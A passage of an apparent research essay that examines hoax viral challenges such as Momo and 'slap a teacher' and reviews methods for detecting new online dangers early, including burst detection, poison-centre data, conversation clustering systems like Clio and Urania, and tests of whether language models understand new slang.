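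Phippen and Bond describe the Blue Whale challenge as "proven to be unfounded", but the evidence does not rule out that someone used the name to pressure a vulnerable teenager. It is safer to conclude that nobody verified the deaths attributed to an organised game.

According to The Conversation, much of the academic research on Blue Whale took for granted that the game existed and was linked to suicides. Even researchers who had studied only how people discussed it on social media called it "a deadly online craze". The most critical work came from journalists. An assistant that trusts journal articles more than news reports would therefore have been more likely to get Blue Whale wrong.

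The Blue Whale story then made Momo more believable. In August 2018, Australia's 9 News compared Momo to Blue Whale, which it said was reportedly linked to more than 100 deaths in Russia. Readers who did not know that the Blue Whale story was doubtful would have taken it as a precedent for Momo.

### Digital ghost stories

Phippen and Bond call such scares digital ghost stories, after the supernatural tales that people used to pass on by word of mouth and embellish each time. They describe the same sequence in each: the media report a threat, official bodies comment on it, social media users spread it, a public outcry follows, and somebody calmly examines the evidence only after all that. Police press offices and online safety companies now fill the roles of Cohen's editors, bishops and experts.

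Phippen and Bond, in *Digital Ghost Stories; Impact, Risks and Reasons*, add that warnings make children curious and send them to the material that worries adults. They accuse schools and other agencies of forgetting basic advice about checking sources, and suggest that some organisations issued warnings to gain recognition. They also ask why the reported deaths so often happen far away, with no inquest or coroner's report to confirm them. The question is useful, but a British reader may fail to find a foreign record that does exist.

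One of Phippen and Bond's three main examples fits the idea less well. Doki Doki Literature Club is a real video game with disturbing themes. After a coroner cited it in connection with a British teenager's death, police forces sent alerts to schools. Phippen and Bond object that people have downloaded the game more than two million times and that there is no evidence that it influences behaviour. But even if most players were unharmed, the game could still have affected one vulnerable person. Unlike the Momo story, this one involved a real product and a coroner who had examined a particular death, so the dispute was about whether the game had contributed to it.

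### The American school scares of 2021

In the autumn of 2021, American schools faced one real trend and two scares for which nobody found evidence. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Slap a Teacher* traces the real one, "devious licks", to a TikTok video of stolen face masks. The video was posted on 1 September and had 239,000 views within a week. Students were soon filming thefts of soap, toilets and the keys to a school bus. TikTok removed the first video on 13 September. Two days later it banned the hashtag, which by then had more than 235 million views.

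View counts don't show how many thefts took place. One video with 3.4 million views showed only a school announcing that the boys' toilets had run out of soap. According to Snopes' *Fears Raised Over ‘Slap a Teacher’ TikTok Challenge* (2021), people also blamed the trend for wider problems, including the closure of a Connecticut high school after a surge of violence and vandalism. The thefts were real, but without a count of them it is hard to know how much the reports exaggerated the trend.

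Late that September, a student in Fresno County, California, gave a teacher a list of supposed TikTok challenges, one for each month of the school year. October's was to slap a staff member. The district's superintendent passed the list to colleagues without investigating where it came from, partly because an investigation might have exposed the student. On the morning of 22 September, a principal posted the list in a private Facebook group for principals. By five that afternoon, it had reached a page for police officers who work in schools. At ten that night, David Gomez, an officer in Idaho with more than 42,000 followers, posted it publicly.

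Gomez had doubts about the list but thought that even a possibility of violence justified a warning. He did not mention his doubts in his post. He had also retyped the list in more polite language, which made the original harder to find by searching for its words.

Institutions then repeated the claim to one another. The Miami-Dade school district threatened to prosecute offenders on 30 September. The next day a South Carolina district blamed the challenge after an elementary school student hit a teacher, although most children that age are too young for a TikTok account and nobody reported a video of the incident. The California Teachers Association cited this case in its own warning four days later. By then Connecticut's attorney general had written to TikTok about the challenge.

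Such incidents were easy to find because students do hit teachers. In a survey by the American Psychological Association, 14% of teachers reported at least one incident of physical violence by a student. If those incidents were spread evenly over a ten-month school year, about 14 in every thousand teachers would have one to report each month, so October would have produced plenty of apparent evidence even without a challenge.

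Abbie Richards, a disinformation researcher, told Vice that she found no TikTok video endorsing the act. TikTok also found none. The company has an interest in that answer, but Jazilah Salam, who conducted the Casebook research, reached the same conclusion from the press coverage. She told Business Insider that none of the many articles she had read cited direct evidence of the challenge on the platform. A USA Today article called it the latest trend to result in charges against students, but also mentioned that a TikTok search for it produced "zero results". The Associated Press still referred to the challenge in mid-December, two months after several outlets had debunked it.

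#### The paid campaign

Facebook's owner, Meta, paid a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, that promoted negative stories about TikTok, a competitor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that the firm pushed "devious licks" stories in local media in four states and Washington, D.C., and in October promoted a Hawaiian news report about "slap a teacher". Free Speech Project's *Facebook hires GOP consulting firm in DC area to smear rival TikTok* reports that the firm's chief executive, Zac Moffat, said the Washington Post, which broke the story, had mischaracterised the work and got key points wrong. Meta's spokesperson said all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny.

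The campaign could not have started the "slap a teacher" rumour if it joined in October, because principals and police officers had already spread the list in September. It may have helped the rumour last. TikTok told Platformer that the coverage had sent its safety staff looking for challenges that did not exist, which took time from real problems (*The lesson Facebook won't learn*).

Reports on the campaign also contain a doubtful claim about where "devious licks" began. The Inquirer cites a podcast investigation that found that rumours of the challenge first spread on Facebook. This is compatible with the TikTok video of 1 September, since students may have posted the thefts on TikTok while adults discussed them on Facebook. But the Free Speech Project says the stunt itself began on Facebook, which the video contradicts. The distinction between the rumours and the stunt may have been lost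 as articles repeated each other.

#### The December threats

The last scare of the year did spread on TikTok. In December, users warned each other of shootings and bombs on the 17th at schools across the country. Security Magazine (2021) reports that the warnings drew millions of views and that schools closed or added security. TikTok said it had found no evidence that such threats started or spread on its platform. Little (2021), in *TikTok and negligent reporting created mass panic*, blames sensational news reports and TikTok's inconsistent moderation, which let the warnings circulate.

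According to ASIS International's *Latest TikTok Trend* (2021), law enforcement officials judged the posts not credible and called them copycat threats. Specific threats were rare, and nearly all the posts about school violence that week came from frightened people telling others to be careful. A filter that measured danger by the number of such posts would have raised a serious alarm.

### Objections to the theory

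People can dismiss real harm by calling an alarm a moral panic. Cohen recognised this and insisted that the label does not mean that nothing happened. He also acknowledged that left-leaning liberals had mostly used it against conservative fears. Someone who had learned only to distrust stories about teenagers and social media might have dismissed the laundry packet reports of January 2018, although poison centres had figures to support them. Similarly, students had hit teachers even though there was no "slap a teacher" challenge.

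Critics also doubt that anyone can measure disproportion. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, concludes that science cannot determine how much concern a threat deserves. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* treats exaggeration as open to empirical study. Goode, in *moral panics and disproportionality*, uses the example of LSD in the 1960s to defend the concept, arguing that critics have judged the concept by criteria that do not apply. Cohen takes a middle position. He imagines a country with about 200 false asylum claims a year and a newspaper that describes it as flooded with bogus applicants. The newspaper is clearly wrong, even without a theory of how much concern is appropriate.

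Slačálek is probably right about moral judgements and Cohen about factual claims. The difficulty matters more for an exaggerated trend such as "devious licks" than for a hoax, because people can agree that the thefts happened and still disagree about how worried a school should be. With a hoax, the first thing to establish is whether anyone took part.

A hoax can also become partly true. Apostolov warns that once such a story is popular, some teenagers will use it to scare their friends or younger children. One of Magid's biggest concerns is suicide contagion, in which reports of suicide increase the risk for vulnerable people. He cites the epidemiologist Madelyn Gould, who is convinced that the effect is real. None of the research on Momo shows that it caused a death in this way. Still, a system that has classified a story as a hoax should be able to change that classification, and it should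 respond with care to a frightened or suicidal child whether or not the game exists.

Collier sees a way to use the same mechanism for good. She describes a study of five schools where students believed bullying was rampant. When they learned that most of their classmates did not bully anyone, bullying fell further. By the same logic, telling teenagers that few people attempt a dangerous challenge may protect them better than telling them it is everywhere.

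### Signs that a reader or a model can check

A report of a challenge should identify who was hurt, where and when, and, most importantly, who established that the person was following a dare. The Argentine girl in the Momo stories was a real child who had died, but local authorities had never confirmed that her death was connected to the challenge. A model that looked only for an age and a place would have accepted the case.

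A real trend should also have posts from people taking part, including some older than the first warnings. There is such a post for "devious licks" but not for "slap a teacher". But an empty search is weaker evidence of a hoax once a platform has restricted the trend. TikTok banned the "devious licks" hashtag and redirected searches for it, so by late September someone looking for it might have found very little, even though the trend was real. Archived copies help, and so do the dates on any remaining posts, since imitators may appear after the warnings.

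The number of sources means little until somebody has traced where each got its information. Suppose every independent report doubled the odds that a story was true. Thirty of them would multiply the odds by about a billion, while thirty copies of one report would only double them. The Mirror's 30 articles on Momo were much closer to copies of one report. A model can follow the links and quotations in each article back to the earliest source and check whether that source saw anything first-hand. For the Manchester story, this would have led to a mother repeating what her son had heard at school.

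Changing details are a weaker sign that a trend is false, because early reports of real events often conflict too. In different versions, Momo was a WhatsApp contact, a figure hidden in cartoons and a hackers' trick to collect personal data. Resemblance to an older story is just as ambiguous. Momo's likeness to Blue Whale should have made people more suspicious, but "slap a teacher" seemed plausible because it resembled "devious licks", which was real.

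A story can fail all these checks and still be true, especially on its first day, when a real challenge may have only a few posts and no confirmed victim. An assistant that has found only warnings can tell a parent that warnings are circulating and that it has found no confirmed case. This is accurate whether the challenge turns out to be real or not.

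## How can a new danger be noticed in its first days?

Platforms can count posts and searches about a new viral challenge within the hour, and hospitals and poison centres can often count injuries within a day. AI companies have a newer source, the questions people ask chatbots. The fastest signals usually give the least information about whether anyone has been hurt.

### Sudden rises in posts and searches

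In November 2021 TikTok extended its hashtag alerts to cover potentially dangerous behaviour, though Evans did not state their threshold or how quickly they reach safety staff. The alerts respond to sudden rises in rule-breaking posts, not in all posts, so a recipe craze should not set them off. But a classifier or moderator must first recognise that a post breaks the rules, which is hardest when the act is new.

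The general method, burst detection, compares how often a term appears now with how often it usually appears. Suppose a term normally appears in 20 posts an hour and now appears in 50. If posts arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically fall from the average, is the square root of the average, or about 4.5 posts here. A count of 50 is therefore about 6.7 standard deviations above average. Chance alone would produce 50 or more posts in about one hour in 80 million.

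But a platform has to watch many terms. Suppose it checks 100,000 of them every hour and raises an alarm when any term's count exceeds its average by three standard deviations. If the counts followed a bell curve, each term would have a 0.135% chance of doing so by chance. That gives about 135 false alarms an hour, or more than 3,000 a day. The real number would be higher, because Poisson counts rise far above their average more often than a bell curve predicts. If every term averaged 20 posts an hour, there would be about 270 false alarms an hour.

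By the same approximation, a threshold of five deviations would leave about five false alarms a week. But a term that averages 20 posts an hour would then have to reach 43 instead of 34 before anyone looked at it, so staff would learn of a slowly growing trend later.

New names are even harder to detect because they have almost no history. If a term appears on average once in ten hours, two posts in the same hour are six standard deviations above the average, yet this happens by chance about every nine days. A platform tracking 100,000 such terms would get nearly 470 false alarms an hour. It therefore also needs a minimum count, and it can't flag a new name until the name reaches that count.

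Posts are not independent, since people copy each other and post more after school. If this doubled the usual spread in the counts, the jump from 20 to 50 posts would be only 3.4 standard deviations. Comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks helps account for daily rhythms, but a harmless dance craze will still produce the same burst as a dangerous one.

### Reports from users and specialists

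Viewers can report a worrying video, which adds a human judgement that a simple count lacks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at TikTok, explain in *When Rules Fall Short* that the company finds videos that may show a new kind of problem through user reports and moderators' own screening. In several past cases, staff took an average of 4.1 days to identify a suspicious video, 7.4 days to settle whether existing rules covered it and 14.3 days to update the rules, a total of 25.8 days.

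The team built a faster version around a model that examines images and text. The model checks whether a video conflicts with the reasoning behind a rule, even if the rule's wording does not cover it. For clickbait, for instance, it checks whether viewers are responding out of genuine interest. It then sets aside videos that existing rules cover, groups the rest and drafts new or revised rules from the groups. Finding an issue this way took 0.7 days on average, and human review took another 7.0 days.

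In a live test, a classifier trained on the updated clickbait rules reduced the share of views going to videos with new issues by 14.9%, from about 47 views per million to 40. The model made mistakes, such as treating "Part 2" on a normal video as a trick to keep people watching, so the human review is necessary. Yu and colleagues tested the system on clickbait and disturbing content, not on dangerous challenges. The system took 7.7 days in total, about as long as Momo took to go from the first British newspaper story to its peak.

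*VLM as Policy* (2025) also uses viewer feedback, along with manual review, to assemble 422 harmful videos from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou for testing moderation systems. It attributes the spread of new kinds of harmful content to slow updates. Another weakness of user reports is that teenagers who enjoy a dare have little reason to report it.

Some platforms give priority to reports from specialist groups, such as child-safety charities and helplines. Their staff hear from worried families and may recognise an old hoax under a new name, but they miss anything nobody reports to them. Their knowledge also may not reach the people who need it. Austria's Safer Internet Centre had called Momo a hoax five months before British schools and police began to warn about it.

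### Injuries and news reports

Poison centres record harm quickly. According to America's Poison Centers' *Poison Exposure Data Dashboards*, new cases enter the American national database every five minutes. The *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* explains that staff can set alerts for the total number of calls or for particular kinds of case, such as those involving one product in one area. *Near-Real-Time Surveillance of Illnesses Related to Shellfish Consumption in British Columbia* (Wan, McIntyre and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar alerting system at the province's poison centre as a case study.

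Whether poison centres notice a new danger early depends heavily on which alerts they have set. American centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, or about 6,600 a day, according to America's Poison Centers (2026). The laundry packet trend of January 2018 produced about four deliberate teenage cases a day, which was far above the usual number but would be too few to notice in a total of that size. Staff could see the trend only if somebody had set an alert for that product and age group, or thought to look. Outsiders may wait much longer than the centres for the data, since the annual report for 2024 came out in May 2026.

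Poison centres can also help to separate harm from worry. The *2016 Annual Report of the University of Kansas Health System* distinguishes calls about an actual exposure from requests for information. A scare in which nobody swallowed anything should therefore raise only the number of information requests. However, America's Poison Centers' *NPDS Non-Member Data Request Form* warns that staff cannot completely verify every report and that the data do not include every exposure. Poison centres are also not the natural place to look for burns, falls or choking.

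Emergency departments see a wide range of injuries. In syndromic surveillance, public health staff look for unusual patterns in patients' symptoms and complaints, often before doctors have confirmed a diagnosis. *A Cross-sectional Survey to Assess Awareness of Syndromic Surveillance by Clinicians* describes American hospitals sending records without names, as often as hourly, for epidemiologists to monitor daily. They can search the notes staff type when a patient arrives. These notes might mention a dare, which has no diagnosis code. ESSENCE, an American system, can add poison-centre calls and school absences to the hospital data, according to *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*.

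These data can give earlier warning than laboratory tests. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* found that emergency department figures in Germany ran about a week ahead of laboratory reports. But false alarms are common. A review, *Syndromic Surveillance*, cites a study of an influenza epidemic in which emergency visits had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 75%, so they would have raised a false alarm in about a quarter of the periods without an epidemic. A viral challenge would be harder to spot than influenza, because it may send only two or three children to hospital, each to a different one.

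Doctors can sometimes recognise a pattern that the software has not been set up to detect. US clinicians first noticed the lung injuries linked to vaping when young adults arrived with respiratory failure. They told public health officials, who then searched the emergency data to count the cases.

Health data are also useful when they show no sign of harm. *Developing a syndromic surveillance tool to support the epidemiological investigation*, which describes England's daily monitoring, uses a definition of surveillance that includes identifying the "absence of impact" of a possible threat. Finding no cases cannot prove that a challenge is a hoax, but it would be strong evidence against a rumour that hundreds of children had gone to hospital.

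News reports can include details that hospital records lack, such as a family's account of a dare. But they appear only after a reporter takes an interest, and many repeat other reports. Incident databases built from the news have both problems. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that catalogues more than 17,000 AI incidents and hazards from news outlets. To find harms that such databases and experts might miss, the researchers looked at what people write on the discussion site Reddit.

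### Grouping conversations without reading them

A worried parent may ask a chatbot about a challenge without posting anything in public. The company that runs the chatbot could learn from many such questions, but the conversations are private and far too numerous for staff to read. Anthropic published one solution in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

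1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm sorts the summaries into groups.
4. A model examines samples from each group and writes a title and description.

For general research, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

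Unlike a fixed list of harms, Clio doesn't need anyone to name the problem first. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a coordinated spam operation. Clio also showed that safety classifiers were wrongly flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, an error that few people would have thought to test for. Questions about the invented "marigold challenge" could likewise form a group even if no safety policy mentioned marigolds.

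For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Dropping the minimum makes small groups visible, which matters when a danger has only just appeared. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the model can misunderstand slang and recent news, and that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. A challenge in its first days may involve all three. For example, the summarising model might file questions about the marigold challenge under gardening.

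#### Stronger privacy and later warnings

Clio's privacy depends largely on models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that private information could leak despite the system's several layers of protection.

*Urania*, a paper by Google researchers (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), had already proposed a mathematical guarantee based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system reveals. In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε, where the operator chooses ε. At ε = 0.04, the probability can change by at most about 4%. Urania adds random noise to the size of each group of conversations, skips groups that appear too small and writes its descriptions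 only from selected keywords.

This guarantee makes early warning harder. It limits how much any single conversation can affect the results, so the first few questions about a new challenge can't affect them much either. The keywords also come from a list of about 200, which may not include the new challenge's name. Liu and colleagues describe ways to add terms from recent conversations, but under the guarantee a term can be added only once enough people are using it. *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with other methods that offer strict guarantees.

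Google has since applied Urania to viral trends. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images over 90 days in early 2026. They identified 375 groups of conversations related to social media and viral trends, including one about crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. They discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. If the sample was spread evenly over the period, a week-long trend would have had to make up about one in every 3,300 conversations that week to be kept.

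Tucker-Ray and colleagues selected the viral groups by matching the groups' titles to trends that the press, social media and blogs had already covered. They published the results in November, at least seven months after the conversations. The study shows that grouping conversations can describe known trends while protecting privacy, but it did not test whether grouping can find a new trend within days.

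Anthropic has renamed Clio as Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic (2026) reports that it passes the grouped data to its Safeguards team when such a study turns up violations of its rules. It also says that because Claude answers the researchers' question for every conversation, a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. For example, a question about whether the user mentions a dangerous challenge would group a father who had heard a rumour with a child who had just tried the stunt.

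#### What a fixed list misses

Rowe and colleagues compared the two approaches, though for harms from AI rather than challenges. They used a model to find 575,000 posts about such harms among 5.7 million Reddit posts spanning 18 months, and to build a list of categories from them. They then compared this list with an expert list of 24 kinds of risk. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. But it contained harms that the expert list lacked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

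A company would do well to use both, since people rarely post about abstract risks and experts may not foresee everyday ones. But the Reddit method would be slow to pick up a new danger. The model extracted short descriptions of the problems in the posts, merged them into about 43,000, then built the categories from only the 20,000 that appeared in the most posts, so it could easily miss a problem that only a few people had mentioned.

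### DriftGuard and gradual change

A classifier can also become less accurate without any sudden burst, because people adopt new coded words or attack new targets. Engineers call this drift. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested a system that looks for drift in online comments and then updates a classifier that labels them toxic or non-toxic. It compares a new batch of comments with an older one and measures changes in:

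- the text as a whole, based on short strings of characters
- the frequency and severity of attacks on people's identity
- how uncertain the classifier is
- how much toxicity the classifier predicts
- the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier misses

If any measure passes its threshold, the system updates the classifier on 800 recent examples. The target mix is 480 toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss (200 of them related to identity), 200 harmless comments that it is likely to flag, and 120 comments that it classifies with low confidence. The update changes only a small part of the model, so it takes less computation than full retraining.

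The researchers ran two tests on stored data. In the first, they trained a classifier on older comments and tested it on comments from 2017. In the second, they tested a classifier on a different dataset, containing hate speech collected to be difficult for such systems. The measure of the text as a whole scored 0.08 and 0.28, below its threshold of 0.30, while the measure of missed toxic comments passed its threshold both times. Someone who monitored only the text as a whole would have missed both changes, though a slightly lower threshold would have caught the second.

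After the update, the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% in the first test and from 71.1% to 85.2% in the second. However, accuracy in the second test was still only 60.1%. The published figures imply that about 55% of the comments in that test were toxic, so flagging every comment would have been about 55% accurate. They also imply that the updated classifier wrongly flagged about seven in ten harmless comments.

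It is also unclear whether carefully choosing the examples helped. The researchers also tried updating with 800 random examples, half toxic and half not. In the first test, the classifier updated with random examples caught a smaller share of the toxic comments (85.0%) than the one updated with chosen examples, but the toxic comments it missed made up a smaller share of all comments (5.0% against 6.1%). These results cannot both come from the same set of comments, because a classifier that catches a smaller share of the toxic ones must miss more of them. The figures are consistent only if about half the comments were toxic in one evaluation and a third in the other. The second test has the same problem. The improvement over not updating at all does not depend on this comparison.

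DriftGuard would probably not notice a new challenge in its first days. Its measure of missed comments depends on people labeling recent examples, and in live use those labels arrive late. Its threshold of half a percentage point also equals about 33 extra missed comments in a batch of 6,500, but a new challenge may have only a dozen posts. The system is better suited to slower changes that affect many comments.

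### Whether a spike means people are taking part

Counts of posts, searches and questions measure attention, and many people who take an interest in something never do it. The school threats of December 2021 drew millions of views, largely because frightened students were warning each other. *Public Interest in a Potentially Harmful, Non–Evidence-Based "Wellness" Practice* (Ottwell, Hartwell and colleagues, 2021) used searches and tweets to measure interest in a risky sunbathing fad that celebrities and the press had publicised. That interest could include people who were curious, amused or appalled. In TikTok's survey, teenagers said they watched videos of other people attempting a challenge to judge the risk before deciding whether to take part.

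Sometimes, though, a rise in posts does reflect what people are doing. *Content and trend analysis of user-generated nicotine sickness tweets* found that posts about feeling ill from nicotine increased over time, and that most described the writers' own symptoms or asked for help. The number of posts would roughly indicate how many people were affected, although some writers may exaggerate and many people who feel ill post nothing.

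The difference is in what the posts contain, so somebody has to sort them. *Social Media Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Drug Safety Communication*, a study of the sleeping drug zolpidem, sorted posts into junk, mere mentions and reports of harmful effects. Staff or a model could sort posts about a challenge into warnings, jokes, questions and first-hand accounts, and count each group.

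Suppose the term that jumped from 20 posts an hour to 50 is the name of a challenge. If 48 of the 50 posts are warnings and two are jokes, the burst is evidence of a scare but not of anyone taking part. If 30 are videos by different people attempting the stunt, people are taking part, even if no hospital has seen an injury yet. Videos can be staged, so exposure calls and emergency visits remain a useful check, and staff could combine these signals into a probability that the danger is real. Even one genuine video of a child doing something that could kill gives an assistant reason to warn a user who asks about the stunt, without calling it a trend.

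## What can a model recognise without having heard of the trend?

To answer a question about a new viral challenge, an assistant has to know which act the name refers to and judge whether that act is dangerous. The effects of heat, electricity and drugs on the body don't change when a new name appears overnight. A model may therefore be able to judge an act correctly long after its training data ends, as long as it can work out what the act is.

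Suppose the "marigold challenge" is to heat a gel-filled toy such as a NeeDoh, and the trend began after a model's June training cutoff. The model's training data doesn't include this use of the name, but it does cover cooking, physics and first aid. If a girl describes the act, the model can warn her that the toy may burst and burn her. If she asks only whether the marigold challenge is safe, her question doesn't indicate that it involves heat or a toy.

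Many questions will fall between these two. The girl might write that her friend burned a hand doing the marigold challenge and ask whether a shorter time would be all right. The burn and the mention of time are clues to the act, so the model may not need to recognise the name. General knowledge has gaps too, since a challenge may involve a drug or gadget that went on sale after the model's training cutoff.

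### How much a name gives away

Some trend names describe the act better than others. "Penny challenge" and "Benadryl challenge" at least identify the object, while "devious licks" gives no hint of theft. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) measured how much this matters for new Korean words. It collected 4,271 words, estimated when each first appeared, and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff.

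In one test, the model had to define a word, either with no context or after seeing one sentence that used it. In another, it had to choose which of four words fit a gap in a sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from three of the newest models, without web search, on words from after the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Defined from the word alone | Defined with one sentence | Chosen from four options |
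|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 12.5 | 17.4 | 90.5 |

One sentence of context more than doubled the scores of two of the models, but they still failed to define most of the words. The samples are small. GPT-5.6 sol's 41.5% comes from 53 words and could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, and its perfect score comes from only 22 questions.

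Words whose parts reveal their meaning were much easier to define. Among words from before its cutoff, Claude Sonnet 5 defined 51% to 62% of these, depending on subject area, but only 5% to 8% of opaque ones. Models can also mistake a new term for an older word with the same spelling. Kim and colleagues give the example of "taco trade", in which "taco" is an acronym, not a food. A model would make the same mistake if it offered gardening tips when asked about the marigold challenge.

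Models struggled even with words that appeared shortly before their cutoff. Five models that the researchers followed year by year could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year. A challenge that spread a few months before the cutoff may therefore be almost as unfamiliar to a model as one that spread afterwards.

### Invented slang for opioids

Drug slang poses a similar problem, because it often gives an ordinary word a second meaning. "Smack" can mean heroin or a slap, and "fenty" can mean the opioid fentanyl or a make-up brand. Researchers who follow the overdose crisis on social media often use a fixed list of words to find posts. If they include "smack", they get thousands of posts about slaps, but if they leave it out, they miss posts about heroin.

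*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could do better. The prompt described the model as "particularly hip with online slang" and asked whether each tweet referred directly to opioid use. Each model reasoned step by step, then answered yes, no or unsure. The study compared the answers with labels one researcher had assigned by hand.

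They reported precision, the share of flagged tweets that were about opioids, and recall, the share of opioid tweets that the model flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

In the first of three tasks, every tweet contained a known ambiguous word. Of 5,895 tweets with "smack", only 28 concerned opioids. The models had F1 scores of 0.540 to 0.862 on these tweets and 0.824 to 0.972 on the "fenty" tweets. Flagging every tweet would have scored 0.009 for "smack" and 0.126 for "fenty". GPT-5 flagged 30 of the "smack" tweets, of which 25 concerned opioids. The human labeller had been unsure about the other five.

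The second task used tweets from people in New York and California, and the researchers did not point the models to any particular word. The models caught between 69% and 97% of the opioid tweets, while six published word lists caught between 5% and 39%. Five of the lists were more precise than most of the models, probably because a tweet that contains a word like "fentanyl" is rarely about anything else. The recall figures may be too high, especially for GPT-4, because the researchers labelled every tweet that GPT-4 flagged but only a sample of the rest.

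The models sometimes picked up opioid references that the labeller had missed. All four flagged a tweet mentioning Actavis that the labeller had marked as unrelated to opioids. The researchers then found that a company called Actavis had made a codeine cough syrup, so the models were probably right.

#### The test with Pokémon names

For the third task, Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things, each containing one of eight ambiguous words. They replaced each of these words with the name of a Pokémon. No model could have learned this slang, because the researchers had just invented it.

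The models classified 90% to 100% of the tweets correctly with the original words, but their average accuracy fell to 78.4% with the Pokémon names. Average precision was 98.1% and average recall was 58.7%, so a typical model caught about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets and wrongly flagged one or two of the others. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's word list caught only the 10% of opioid tweets that happened to contain other words on the list, and a second list caught none.

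The models recognised the new slang about six times in ten with only a single short post as context. The researchers didn't vary the amount of context, so the study cannot show how much an extra sentence or an earlier message would help. The researchers also told the models in the prompt to look for opioids, whereas an assistant that receives a child's question about the marigold challenge has no such hint that the subject is dangerous.

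A recall of 59% is a more serious problem for some uses than for others. A safety team that finds a few posts with a new word can add the word to its list and search for the rest, as the researchers point out. But an assistant talking to one child may get only one message, and if it misses the meaning, nobody else is likely to correct it.

### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Hatevolution*, where they tested 20 models on hate speech as the language changed. In the first experiment, they asked each model whether each of 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 was respectful or toxic, then calculated F1 scores for each year.

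Most models' scores on hateful posts fell. GPT-4o, the best overall, dropped from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and mT0-large, an open model, dropped from 0.50 to 0.38. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on the older meanings of words such as "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. A model that had mostly seen the word in recipes could miss the insult. This is plausible, but the study gives no results for "gammon". Most of the models with a known cutoff also had training data that ran to 2022 or later, so they could have learned the newer meanings.

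#### Why the falling scores are misleading

The mix of posts changed over the period, which could explain much of the fall. One model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly flagged a hateful post, yet its score on non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If a model labels every post as non-hateful, that score depends only on the share of posts that are non-hateful. FLAN-T5-small's scores therefore suggest that the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022.

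When fewer posts are hateful, a larger share of a model's flags are false alarms, so its F1 score on hateful posts falls even if the model is as good as before. Working backwards from the published scores allows for this, and implies that GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while mT0-large caught about 48% in both. GPT-4o did wrongly flag more of the harmless posts, about 36% compared with 30%, but the scores also imply that the 2017 sample had only about 120 posts, so this difference could be chance.

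The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these models had become worse at finding hate speech. A problem with particular new insults may still not show up in the results, since a model could miss those insults and do better on other posts.

#### Swapping in new words

In the second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new words more directly, using 341 pairs of sentences that were the same except that the second used a recent synonym, such as "doomscrolling", in one place. Both sentences should get the same label, but GPT-4o labelled them differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic text, did so in only 2.9% and was also the most accurate.

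Only about 6% of the sentences seem to have been hateful, judging by the scores of models that gave every sentence the same label. Many of GPT-4o's changes must therefore have involved harmless sentences, so an unfamiliar word can also affect whether a model wrongly flags a harmless sentence. However, the study did not test swaps between ordinary synonyms. A model might change its answer nearly as often if "sofa" replaced "couch", and the newness of the words would then explain little of the effect.

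### How both results can hold

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, models made mistakes after researchers replaced a familiar word with a new one, but still classified most of the texts correctly. Carpenter and colleagues compared the models with word lists, which cannot recognise new slang at all, while Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared them with a model that new words would not affect.

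What a model can recognise also depends on the rest of the message. A tweet about buying something, taking it and feeling high still describes drug use even if the drug has a new name. But if someone calls a politician a gammon, most of the insult is in that one word, and a reader who does not know it has few other clues.

A question about a viral challenge may or may not contain a clue to the danger. "How long do I heat it for the marigold challenge?" mentions heat, which a model could recognise as a possible hazard without having heard of the challenge, but "My son wants to do the marigold challenge" gives only the name. The opioid results give some reason for optimism about the first question but very little about the second.

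### Language that adults think is harmless

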